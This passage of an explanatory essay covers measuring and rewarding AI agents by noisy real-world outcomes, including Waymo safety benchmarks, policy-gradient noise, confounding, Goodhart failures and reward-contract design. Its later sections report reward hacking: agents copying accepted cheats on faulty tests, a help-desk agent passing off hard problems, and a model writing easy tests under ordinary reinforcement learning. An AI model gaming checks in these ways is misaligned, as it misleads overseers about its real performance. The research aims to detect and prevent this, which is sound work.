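The matching leaves out other differences. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because human mileage data are annual averages, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its cars drive more at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage; if they drive less, it overstates the advantage. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

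These errors could account for the whole effect only if they made the benchmark 5.6 times too high. Front-to-rear crashes are a rough negative control, because a car has limited control over whether another driver hits it from behind. A fair comparison should therefore show a smaller reduction in these crashes than in others. The reduction was 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections, which supports Waymo's case. Even if a faulty benchmark produced the entire 48% reduction and was equally wrong for every type of crash, correcting it would leave 66% fewer injury crashes overall.

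The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that IIHS researchers judged which Waymo crashes were serious enough for a police report, and counted 64. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

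A historical comparison is much more convincing for an effect this large than for cloud seeding, where a 5% error in the control can create or hide the whole effect. A large effect would also make a randomised trial relatively quick. If a ride-hailing company randomly sent either a Waymo or a human driver, roughly 5 million miles in each group would be enough to detect an 82% reduction from the benchmark rate.

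### Correcting usage logs with a small experiment

Companies have far more usage logs than randomised trials, but users choose which AI model to use, and their reasons can also affect how they rate the result. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how a small experiment can correct for this bias when the company can rerun the models.

Suppose half of a company's users like short summaries and half like long ones. The table gives their average ratings out of 100.

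| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like short ones | 90 | 50 |
| Users who like long ones | 10 | 90 |
| All users | 50 | 70 |

Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. If each user chooses the model that suits them, the average rating in the logs will be 82 for A and 74 for B. Model A looks better because the users who choose it like what it usually writes.

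The company can instead assign models at random to a small number of users and record their ratings. This gives the bottom row of the table, the average rating r(*m*) for each kind of output *m*. Rerunning each model on stored requests shows how often it produces each kind, p(*m* | model). The model's value for the whole population is then

value = Σ p(*m* | model) × r(*m*)

This is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 for model A and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 for model B, so B is better. The experiment can be small because every rating of a short summary helps evaluate both models, and the company can rerun the models as often as it likes without bothering users.

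The logs in this method make the estimate of r(*m*) more precise, by showing in general what makes a good summary, but they don't remove any bias. In one benchmark, Jin and Syrgkanis measured how much quality a company would lose by choosing models from each estimate. With 20 randomised ratings, the loss was 0.0170 points on a scale from 0 to 1 using the experiment alone, and 0.0128 using the best method that added 2,000 log entries. With 200 randomised ratings, the loss from the experiment alone was slightly lower, at 0.0121. The summaries and scores were real, but the researchers simulated how users chose models.

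The method works only if the stored request includes everything that affects the model's output and the choice of model affects the rating only through that output. It can therefore evaluate a single response but not a long conversation, in which the user's replies shape what the model does next. It also can't evaluate METR's no-AI condition, because nobody can rerun a developer on the same task.

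### Separating the AI from the people around it

AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 4% in its first month, with an interval from 3% more errors to 11% fewer. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, told them how often they left red alerts unresolved and compared them with their colleagues. It had also made the software faster. The 13% reduction comes from the period after these changes, so it combines the effects of the AI and the coaching. Clinicians might have made fewer errors with coaching alone.

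Penda could have separated the two, because AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Managers could have used those records to coach a random half of each group. The table shows invented results for such a trial.

| Treatment errors per 100 visits | No coaching | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts hidden | 50 | 46 |
| Alerts shown | 48 | 43 |

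Together, the alerts and coaching reduce errors by 14%, from 50 to 43. If the clinics would coach their staff anyway, showing the alerts reduces errors by only 6.5%, from 46 to 43. The coaching also relies on the AI to find the errors, so measuring the AI's whole contribution would require another group, coached by managers who review the notes themselves.

The contrail trial likewise measured the combined effect of a forecast, planning software and the cooperation of dispatchers and pilots. To isolate the effect of the machine-learning forecast, the airline would have to give some routes avoidance plans based on an ordinary weather forecast. METR's first trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, and they didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

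Waymo's cars have no human driver who could account for part of the reduction in injury crashes, but the benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers. If sober people in new cars had half the benchmark's rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64% rather than 82%. The 82% is the right figure for a city that wants to know what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mile of driving. The lower figure would be more relevant to a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful driver in a new car.

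## What does an agent learn when rewarded for a noisy outcome?

Developers can use real-world outcomes to train an AI system as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before high rewards. If the drone agent's reward is a rain gauge reading, then the agent, like the researchers who run seeding trials, never observes how much rain would have fallen if it had acted differently.

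### What one storm teaches

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|x) is the probability that it chooses action a in situation x. After each storm, a policy gradient method changes the policy's settings in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a|x)

Here R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a|x) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline b, which can be zero, is an estimate of the expected reward that doesn't depend on the action. Averaged over many storms, these updates point in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

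Suppose the agent seeds half of all storms at random, and its policy has a single setting that makes seeding more likely. In the simplest policy of this kind, the direction is +½ after a seeded storm and −½ after an unseeded one. Natural rain averages 10 millimetres per storm with a standard deviation of 10, and seeding adds 1 millimetre. With no baseline, the average update is

½ × (½ × 11) + ½ × (−½ × 10) = 0.25

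so over time the agent learns to seed. Natural rain cancels out because it counts in favour of seeding as often as against it. Any noise that is independent of the action cancels in the same way and leaves the average update correct.

Single updates can still be badly wrong. A 30-millimetre storm produces an update of +15 if the agent happened to seed it and −15 if it didn't. Either is 60 times the size of the average update.

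Subtracting a baseline removes some of this noise, as a control area does in a seeding trial. The subtraction doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The table assumes a forecast as good as Israel 4's, with a correlation of 0.85.

| Baseline | Standard deviation of one update | Chance that 30 storms push the agent the wrong way | Storms for 80% power |
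|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 43% | 5,200 |
| Average rain | 5.0 | 39% | 2,500 |
| Forecast | 2.6 | 30% | 690 |

With the forecast, the agent needs 690 storms to detect a 10% effect, as many as a trial like Israel 4 would need, because it is making the same comparison. But the agent changes its policy without waiting for a significant result. Even with the forecast, three winters in ten would make it less likely to seed.

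### Moving to the wet catchments

Now suppose the agent can also choose where to work. Storms bring 20 millimetres to wet catchments and 5 to dry ones, and seeding adds nothing. If the water agency sends the drones to both kinds equally often, the average reward is 12.5. If the agent chooses, it will learn to work only in wet catchments, and its average reward will rise by 60%, to 20, without any extra water.

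Here the catchment's climate is a confounder, because it affects both where the agent works and how much rain falls there. More data reduces the error from noise, but it only makes the agent more likely to choose wet catchments. The learning algorithm is working correctly, since moving to a wet catchment does raise the reward by 15 millimetres.

An agent that could improve at both choosing catchments and seeding would also learn to choose catchments much faster. If rain within each catchment has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, it takes about 11 storms to detect a difference of 15 millimetres between catchments. Detecting a 1-millimetre effect of seeding takes 2,500 storms with the same kind of baseline.

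Subtracting the overall average of 12.5 doesn't help, because wet catchments still give +7.5 and dry ones −7.5. If the developer instead subtracts each catchment's own usual rain, the reward averages zero in both and the agent has no reason to move. Because the amount subtracted now depends on which catchment the agent chooses, this changes what the agent is trained to do as well as reducing noise. That change is the right one here if the estimates of usual rain are accurate.

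The same thing can happen wherever an agent can turn down work. The earlier help desk agent solves 70% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. If it receives equal numbers of each and is rewarded for the share it solves of the problems it keeps, it can raise its score from 55% to 70% by passing every hard problem to the staff. Training favours whatever raises the reward, so the agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive.

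Confounding can also mislead an agent that learns from other people's records. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes this off-policy learning from online learning, in which the agent acts and observes the results. Suppose human dispatchers looked at the sky and seeded 80% of wet storms but only 20% of dry ones, without recording why. With the same rainfall figures, seeded storms average 17 millimetres and unseeded ones 8. An agent trained on these records will learn that seeding adds 9 millimetres, however many records it has. If it seeded storms at random, it would find that seeding adds nothing.

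### Replaying the same storm

Subtracting a forecast from the reward removes only the variation that meteorologists can predict. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, propose a baseline that also removes the variation they can't predict. Suppose the forecast was 10 millimetres of rain and a seeded storm brought 31. Subtracting the forecast credits the agent with 21 millimetres. If a model could replay the same storm without seeding and produced 30 millimetres, the agent would be credited with 1.

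Their method, REINFORCE Look Back, starts from a real episode. A counterfactual world model predicts how the episode would have differed under other actions, keeping everything outside the agent's control the same. The baseline for each version of the episode is the average reward of the other versions. An ordinary world model would generate new weather for each action, so the comparison would mix the effect of the action with luck.

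Kim and colleagues prove that the average update is correct if the replays are exact, the agent draws its alternative actions independently, and the environment's randomness is independent of the policy and across steps. Any causal model that gives the right probabilities for what happens next will do, even if it doesn't match the true mechanism.

For the method to be less noisy than independent simulations, luck has to matter more than the interaction between luck and the action. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

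σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) × σ_inter

Here σ_luck is the standard deviation of the reward due to luck alone, σ_inter measures how much the effect of an action varies with luck, and m is the number of versions compared. With four versions, the condition holds if σ_luck is at least about 3.8 times σ_inter. If seeding adds 10% to every storm, σ_luck is about 21 times σ_inter, so the condition easily holds. It fails if the agent is choosing between two basins with unrelated weather, because a wet storm in one doesn't help predict what the other would have received.

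The researchers first tested the method on simple choice problems. As they added noise, standard methods quickly got worse, while Look Back continued to learn. They then tried the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser, in which the player avoids randomly placed obstacles. Over 15 training runs, agents trained with exact replays hit 3.3% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.3% for agents trained with independent simulations. The 7.3% average had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, about what one failed run and 14 good ones would produce. The method's main advantage in this game may therefore be that it fails less often. Agents trained with a learned model instead of exact replays hit 3.8%.

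For cloud seeding, the difficulty is getting the model. When the agent compares a real storm with its replay, the difference is the model's estimate of what seeding does. If silver iodide has no effect in the model, every replay will bring the same rain as the real storm, and the agent will never learn to seed.

In the choice problems, Kim and colleagues trained their models on pairs of outcomes with the same random draws, which nobody can obtain from real weather. In the dinosaur game, they trained on ordinary play, but the effect of a jump is obvious on the screen. A weather model would have to learn the effect of seeding from the same noisy storms that made the problem hard. They also leave to future work any hidden causes that persist over time and affect both actions and outcomes. An unrecorded difference between catchments would be one such cause.

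### Skill, luck and delay

When an episode has many actions, the agent also has to work out which of them mattered. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tests this with a 100-step task. The first action leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward regardless of the agent's later actions.

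An untrained agent that acts at random averages ½ on both branches, so its results don't yet show that the skill branch is better. The paper's method takes a completed run, redraws some of the actions and compares the outcomes. Suppose a run on the skill branch earned 1. Apart from a small discount for delay, redrawing only the last action would give ½ on average, redrawing only the first would give ¾, and redrawing both would give ½.

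The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff, averages each action's contribution over every order in which the actions could be redrawn. The last action gets ⅜ and the first gets ⅛, which add up to the ½ by which the run beat the agent's average. On the luck branch, the last action gets zero because changing it wouldn't affect the coin toss. The first action gets ¼ if the toss succeeds and −¼ if it fails, which averages to zero.

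Without extra noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, which is six times the skill branch's potential advantage of ½. With this noise, the new method outperformed all of them, and two widely used methods, REINFORCE and PPO, failed completely. The new method needs an extra simulated run for each real one, but on this task it learned in less than a quarter as many episodes.

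Once a replay departs from what actually happened, Li and colleagues draw new chance events from that point on, whereas Look Back, by Kim and colleagues, keeps the original ones. Keeping them makes more sense for weather, because Tuesday's storm would still have arrived if the drones had stayed on the ground on Monday.

A second task tested delayed rewards. The agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row to earn the full reward, but could stop at any step for about half as much. Every method started with one example of a successful run. Beyond 10 steps, only the Shapley method kept working reliably, and it needed a memory that replayed the most informative runs. The Shapley method used 16 simulated runs per episode, so it reduced the number of episodes but not the total computation.

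### Ninety mornings at a produce wholesaler

Language model agents face a similar delay when they run a business. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, gave 16 leading models a simulated job buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. In many of the runs, restaurants that received less than they ordered gradually ordered less. Repeated shortfalls of 10% lost the wholesaler two-thirds of their business after three weeks. An agent could prevent this by covering shortfalls with emergency purchases, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

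Across 859 runs, only three models did better on average than a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 a quarter. The best, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $7,749, and a script based on experienced buyers' practices earned $10,795.

The agents' own decisions made the sales records misleading, because the records didn't show what customers would have bought when the shelves were empty. If a shop could sell 100 boxes a day but stocks 60, it records sales of 60, and a buyer who trusts that number will keep ordering 60. The fixed rule corrected for this unrecorded demand. All nine models that the researchers studied in detail bought 5 to 42% less than the rule did.

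In 69 of the 323 quarters (21%) with customers who could reduce their orders, the agent wrote that falling orders were linked to its own earlier shortfalls. It did this and also protected all the restaurants within three days in only 12 quarters (3.7% of the 323). These figures somewhat understate how well the agents did, because an agent that protected its customers from the start had no fall in orders to explain. But on day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it didn't turn on protection until day 71.

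In one run, Gemini 4 Argon found the cause with its own small experiment. It protected two restaurants on day 2. By day 10, their orders were unchanged, while orders from the four unprotected restaurants had roughly halved, so it protected those too. It hadn't chosen the first two at random, but the difference was large enough to be convincing and to act on.

Improvement during a run doesn't prove that an agent is learning from consequences. In quarters when shortfalls drove customers away, Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection by 13 percentage points between days 14 and 88, compared with 26 points in normal quarters, when shortfalls had no such effect. Across the nine models, the average increase was only 1.5 points larger when customers were leaving, and no model had a difference clearly above zero.

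The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They restored a past run to a morning between days 60 and 85, had the model finish the quarter four times with the same future random draws, and rewarded each attempt that earned more than the original run. Rewarding the model in dollars had worked badly because a crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000. Suppose three attempts lose $3,000 each and the fourth crashes. Each of the three is compared with the average of the other attempts, a loss of about $23,700, so it looks more than $20,000 better than expected, and training reinforces whatever the model did. The researchers therefore used a pass-or-fail reward, which prevents one crash from dominating but treats a gain of $1 the same as a gain of $5,000.

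On a business it had not seen before, the trained model withdrew customer protection once a quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It still lost money, but $1,489 less per quarter than the untrained model, with a standard error of $1,133. Training clearly changed the model's behaviour, but 12 quarters per model were too few to show that it raised profit. If the true gain is $1,489 per quarter, detecting it reliably would take about 55 quarters per model.

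### Training on clicks

Meta had far more data when it trained a model to write Facebook ads. The company started with about 7 million pairs of ads that had the same image and target audience but different text (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). It used these pairs to train a reward model to predict which text would get more clicks, then trained the ad-writing model to score well on it. Advertisers care more about purchases, but purchases are so rare that they would have been a much noisier reward.

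The reward model picked the text with more clicks only 57% of the time, but luck limits how accurate any model could be. An ad near Meta's minimum of 2,000 views, with a click rate of 3%, gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8. If one text is truly 5% better than the other, the worse one will still get more clicks nearly 40% of the time, so even a perfect model would be right only about 61% of the time. A small advantage on each pair can still be useful across millions of pairs.

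For 10 weeks in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to either the new model, AdLlama, or an earlier version trained to imitate good ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03, 95% interval 0.7% to 13%). Because the result only just reached significance, the true gain may be smaller.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Facebook tends to show the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from rather than from better writing. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether purchases increased.

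### When rare errors dominate the reward

Training AdLlama for too long against an imperfect reward model also made its ads repetitive or irrelevant, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. The researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of AdLlama.

Developers also try to prevent this by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while behaving almost identically to the original and being no more useful.

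Such a policy behaves normally except that, with a small probability of 10/t, it produces an output whose reward is too high by more than t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, whatever the value of t. If the original model makes errors that large with probability 1/t³, the policy's KL divergence from it is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. The KL penalty therefore approaches zero as the errors become rarer and larger. If the original model's errors are light-tailed, with probability e^(−t) instead, the divergence stays at about 10.

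The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They proved that when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the results. In practice, errors are probably related to quality, which they think explains why reward models still go wrong.

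Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that a relationship between the true goal and the error doesn't change the outcome when both are light-tailed. That can't hold for every possible relationship, because Kwa and colleagues had already given a counterexample in which only outputs of ordinary quality have errors, so the highest scores go to ordinary outputs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation as remaining useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and becoming useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

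A simpler method is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that this avoids the severe form of the problem for many heavy-tailed rewards, though not for errors as extreme as those in the 1/t³ example.

Rainfall is heavy-tailed too, but an agent can't exploit natural rain that it can't choose or influence. The danger comes from errors it can affect, for instance if a certain flight path occasionally makes a gauge record far too much rain. Capping the reward at 20 millimetres per storm would limit the damage, but it would also remove any reason to add water to the largest storms, which bring much of the season's total. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses if its rewards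 were capped.

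## How should a reward for real-world effects be designed?

A reward for real-world effects should go to agents that cause them and to few that are merely lucky. Benjamini and colleagues put the standard error of Israel 4's estimate at 0.07 on the log scale after seven winters. For a single winter it would be about 0.185 (0.07 × √7).

Suppose a water agency gives 100 drone agents a basin each, tests each agent for a winter in a randomised trial of that precision, and pays a bonus for any estimate above 10%. Suppose also that none of the agents has any effect. The 10% threshold is 0.095 on the log scale, about half a standard error above zero, so about 30 agents earn the bonus by chance. The highest of the 100 estimates is typically 2.5 standard errors above zero, which makes that agent appear to have raised precipitation by 59%.

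Longer evaluation helps, though slowly:

| Winters of data | Standard error | Useless agents paid | Apparent gain of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 30% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.093 | 15% | 26% |
| 7 | 0.070 | 9% | 19% |

In every row, an agent that truly adds 10% would earn the bonus only half the time, because the estimate of its effect is as likely to fall below 10% as above it.

The agency can also shrink each estimate towards zero before paying. If the agents' true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation τ, and the estimates have a standard error σ, the best guess at an agent's true effect on the log scale is

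estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.05, this multiplies a one-winter estimate by 0.07, which reduces the apparent 59% to about 3%. After seven winters the multiplier is 0.34. Operators will argue for a large τ, but with 100 agents the agency can estimate it from their results. If those results scatter by no more than 0.185, luck can explain all the differences between agents, and τ is close to zero.

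Testing the winners again on new data works because luck doesn't carry over. Suppose 10 of the 100 agents truly add 10% and the rest add nothing. After one winter, about 27 useless agents and 5 useful ones pass the 10% bar. If the agency tests those 32 for another six winters and ignores the first winter's data, about 3 useless agents and 2 or 3 useful ones pass again. The share of useful agents among those that pass rises from about one in six to nearly half, which is much better but still a poor basis for a large bonus.

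### No rain, no pay

Contracts that pay only for success look safe for the buyer. In December 1915, San Diego's city council agreed to pay the rainmaker Charles Hatfield $10,000 if he filled Morena Reservoir. One councilman reasoned, "It's heads the city wins, tails Hatfield loses" (quoted in Patterson, 1970, Journal of San Diego History).

If an agency pays an agent in proportion to the estimated increase in precipitation and collects nothing when the estimate is negative, an agent with no effect will on average be paid for an 8% increase after one winter. This happens because the agent profits from chance increases without owing anything for chance decreases.

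Hatfield's 1912 contract at Hemet, California, was even more generous. It paid $1,000 for each inch of rain in March and April, up to four inches, and deducted nothing for rain that would have fallen anyway. April rainfall there averaged 2.5 inches, so with ordinary weather he would have earned about $2,500 in that month alone.

At Morena, 28 inches fell in January 1916 and the reservoir overflowed for the first time since it was built in 1897. The same storms destroyed another dam, killing about 20 people by later estimates. When Hatfield asked for his money, the city attorney got him to agree that the city shouldn't pay for what nature did. Hatfield claimed direct credit for only 4 billion of the 10 billion gallons needed, so the attorney said he hadn't fulfilled his contract. The city's lawyers later offered to recommend payment if he accepted responsibility for the flood, and he refused.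 The two sides had never put the agreement in writing or settled how to separate Hatfield's rain from nature's and who would pay for damage.

A decision to renew a contract can also act as a reward. Rain Enhancement Technologies leases out towers that release electrical charges into clouds, at about $100,000 a year each. It says one near Moab, Utah, brought 15% more snow last winter, or 8,750 acre-feet, which would cost about $11 an acre-foot. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *As the West dries up* (2026), republished from The New York Times, a board member of the local water agency says the gamble will have succeeded if next winter looks similar or better. If the results were as noisy as Israel 4's, a tower with no effect would appear to add 15% or more in over one winter in five, and in two consecutive winters about 5% of the time. These chances are probably higher in practice, because the company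 compares the tower's results with estimates of natural snow. There is no control cloud, as the article points out, but the operator could switch the tower on and off at random, as the Oman trial did with its ionisers.

### Five ways to be paid for nothing

Paid parties can also improve their odds by choosing favourable cases. Hatfield studied tables of rainfall statistics in public libraries and drew up his own contracts. Patterson reports that most people who talked to Hatfield at length thought he had convinced himself that he could make rain. An operator's sincerity doesn't protect the buyer, because picking promising places and months improves the odds whether or not the operator is honest.

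Stopping at a high point is almost as easy. Suppose a useless agent can claim its bonus after any of five winters, once the average of its estimates to date exceeds 10%. It will succeed 43% of the time, compared with 12% if it has to wait for all five winters.

Hatfield's supporter Fred Binney gave an early example of choosing a control after seeing the results. While the San Diego storms were still under way, he wrote to a newspaper that Morena had already received 4.5 inches more than its usual yearly rainfall of 21.5 inches, while his control, Lake Cuyamaca, higher in the mountains, was 4.79 inches short of its usual 36. He called this scientific proof. His figures give a double ratio of about 1.40, an apparent 40% increase.

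Some people alter what rain gauges record. Two Colorado farmers agreed to pay more than $6.5 million to resolve allegations that they tampered with rain gauges in 2016 and 2017, according to the US Department of Justice. Their federal crop insurance paid out when precipitation was low, so they stood to profit if the gauges recorded less rain than fell.

The remaining method is to harm the comparison group, which raises the double ratio even if the target gains nothing. In cloud seeding, such harm would more likely be accidental. The World Meteorological Organization has cautioned that seeding might change precipitation farther downwind and has called for more research, according to The Salt Lake Tribune.

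### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing what the developer wanted. An agent that controls many drones may share records with other agents, so if one agent finds an exploit, the others can use it too.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work by their teammates.

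Rejecting the cheats reduced copying but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. So if other agents can read how a false result was produced, some may copy it even after a water agency detects it and refuses to pay. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two.

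Agents cheated more often when Vaid described the reward. Among agents working alone that started with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these rates may not apply to agents doing other work.

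### A contract that paid against a control group

Some public contracts already base payment on a randomised comparison. Village Enterprise, a non-profit, gives very poor households in Kenya and Uganda small grants and business training. Under a development impact bond, investors financed the programme and donors paid according to its measured effect. An independent evaluator randomly assigned 241 villages to the programme and 241 to a control group (Jimenez Gallardo, Kananu and colleagues, 2021, *Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond Evaluation Findings*). The evaluator registered its analysis in advance and excluded villages that shared a water source or, depending on the country, a trading centre or cattle dip, because the programme's effects might have spread between them.

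Households offered the programme consumed $9.88 more a month than control households, an increase of 6.3%. If *c* is that monthly gain, the contract's formula for the payment per household was

24.3*c* − 77 + 120*c*

The first term is the gain over the 24.3 months, on average, since the grants, and the second subtracts the average grant of $77. The third is the present value of a permanent gain, discounted at 10% a year. The total is $1,348, of which $1,185 comes from assuming the gain is permanent. The contract capped this payment at $265 per household and total payments at $4.28 million, and Village Enterprise received the maximum.

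Because of the caps, an estimated gain of only $1.70 a month would have earned just as much, as long as the estimated effect on households' assets wasn't negative. The standard error was also $1.70, so a programme with no effect could have had up to a 16% chance of earning the maximum. Luck is an implausible explanation for the actual estimate, which was almost six standard errors above zero. Even without the permanent gain, the formula would have paid all but about $90,000 of the maximum. But the example shows that even a well-run trial can feed into a formula that rewards a very small estimate.

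Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing a payment scheme called ACCESS for technology-supported care. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, ties payments to controlling or improving measures such as blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, and lists AI diagnostics among the tools that care providers might use (CMS, 2025). Healthcare Innovation's *CMS to Test 'Outcome-Aligned Payments' for Tech-Supported Care* explains that the scheme compares each patient's results with that patient's own starting point.

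Patients who start with bad readings often improve without treatment. Suppose blood pressure readings average 130, with a correlation of 0.7 between one visit and the next. Patients who enrol with a reading of 150 will average 144 at the next visit even if nobody treats them. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group to help evaluate the scheme as a whole. It could also use that group to estimate how much improvement to subtract before paying each provider.

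### A reward rule, worked through to the payment

A contract for the hypothetical drone fleet could combine these protections in seven terms.

1. The contract names the outcome, which is average precipitation at twelve listed gauges. Every storm with a forecast of at least 2 millimetres is eligible, and the agent can't decline one.
2. A system outside the agent's control tosses a coin for each eligible storm, and the drones stay on the ground if it comes up tails.
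3. Before each toss, the same system stores the national weather service's forecast for every gauge.
4. The water agency maintains the gauges, and someone who doesn't know the assignments checks the readings.
5. The contract includes the code for a single analysis. It calculates the double ratio of measured to forecast precipitation, then halves the effect on the log scale to shrink it.
6. The agency covers the cost of flying each winter but calculates the reward only after the seventh, however good the early results look.
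7. The agency applies the same analysis to a basin downwind and adds any gain or subtracts any loss there.

Halving is the right amount of shrinkage if τ is 0.07, the same as the standard error after seven winters.

Suppose the fleet seeds 103 storms and leaves 103 unseeded. The seeded storms average 17.6 millimetres and the unseeded ones 15.0, while the stored forecasts average 12.8 for the seeded storms and 12.0 for the unseeded ones. The double ratio is (17.6/15.0) / (12.8/12.0) = 1.10. Halving the logarithm of this ratio gives a ratio of 1.049, so the contract credits the fleet with an increase of 4.9%, or 0.82 millimetres per seeded storm.

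Over 103 storms this comes to 84 millimetres. The basin covers 100 square kilometres, so each millimetre is 100,000 cubic metres and the total is 8.4 million cubic metres. At an agreed price of 5 cents per cubic metre of precipitation, the fleet earns about $422,000.

In the downwind basin, which is the same size, the seeded storms average 10 millimetres and the double ratio is 0.98. Halving that 2% shortfall gives a loss of 1%, or about 1 million cubic metres over the seven winters. The agency deducts $52,000 and pays the operator about $370,000. The downwind estimate is far too noisy to prove harm, but counting gains as well as losses keeps the deduction from systematically favouring either side.

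Under this rule, a useless fleet can still profit from luck. It will earn well over $100,000 on average if the agency never collects when the total is negative. The agency could ask for a deposit at the start and deduct negative totals from it, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. If small operators can't afford the deposit, the agency would have to accept some payments for luck to get more bidders.

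### What the holdout costs

If seeding truly increases precipitation by 10%, leaving 103 storms unseeded gives up about 15 million cubic metres of it, worth about $770,000 at the contract price, or twice the operator's reward. Leaving only a fifth of the storms unseeded would reduce the loss to about $310,000 but raise the standard error from 0.07 to 0.087. If seeding doesn't work, the holdout loses no precipitation and saves the cost of the flights.

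Slow feedback is harder to avoid. According to the Government Outcomes Lab's *Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond*, the bond launched in late 2017 and made its final payments in 2022. In between, the pandemic forced the evaluator to combine two planned surveys into one, and the parties amended the contract to repay some costs early. An agent that handles thousands of customers a day can collect enough cases much sooner, but the reward still has to wait for slow outcomes, such as whether a patient stays healthy.

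Holdouts also raise ethical questions when they involve people. Almost 17,000 eligible households in the control villages received nothing from Village Enterprise. Withholding a programme is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it works, or when there isn't enough money for everyone and a lottery is a fair way to choose. It is much harder to defend once the benefit is well established, especially if a delay could do permanent harm. People in the ACCESS control group keep their regular Medicare services, so they give up less. After a trial has shown a large benefit, an agency can reduce the holdout or compare two versions of the agent instead.

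### Rewarding approved actions

Process supervision avoids much of the noise by rewarding an agent for steps that an overseer considers good, regardless of the outcome. A meteorologist could score each of the drone agent's flight plans before launch, based on whether the cloud seems to contain supercooled water and whether the wind will carry the silver iodide into it. The agent would get useful feedback from every plan, whereas detecting a 10% effect from outcomes would take 690 storms.

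Scoring the steps isn't enough if the agent can still learn to set up a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that prevents this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to interfere with a gauge today because the readings will be higher tomorrow. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with

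immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still make long-term plans, but training favours only those that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower measured score and better programs.

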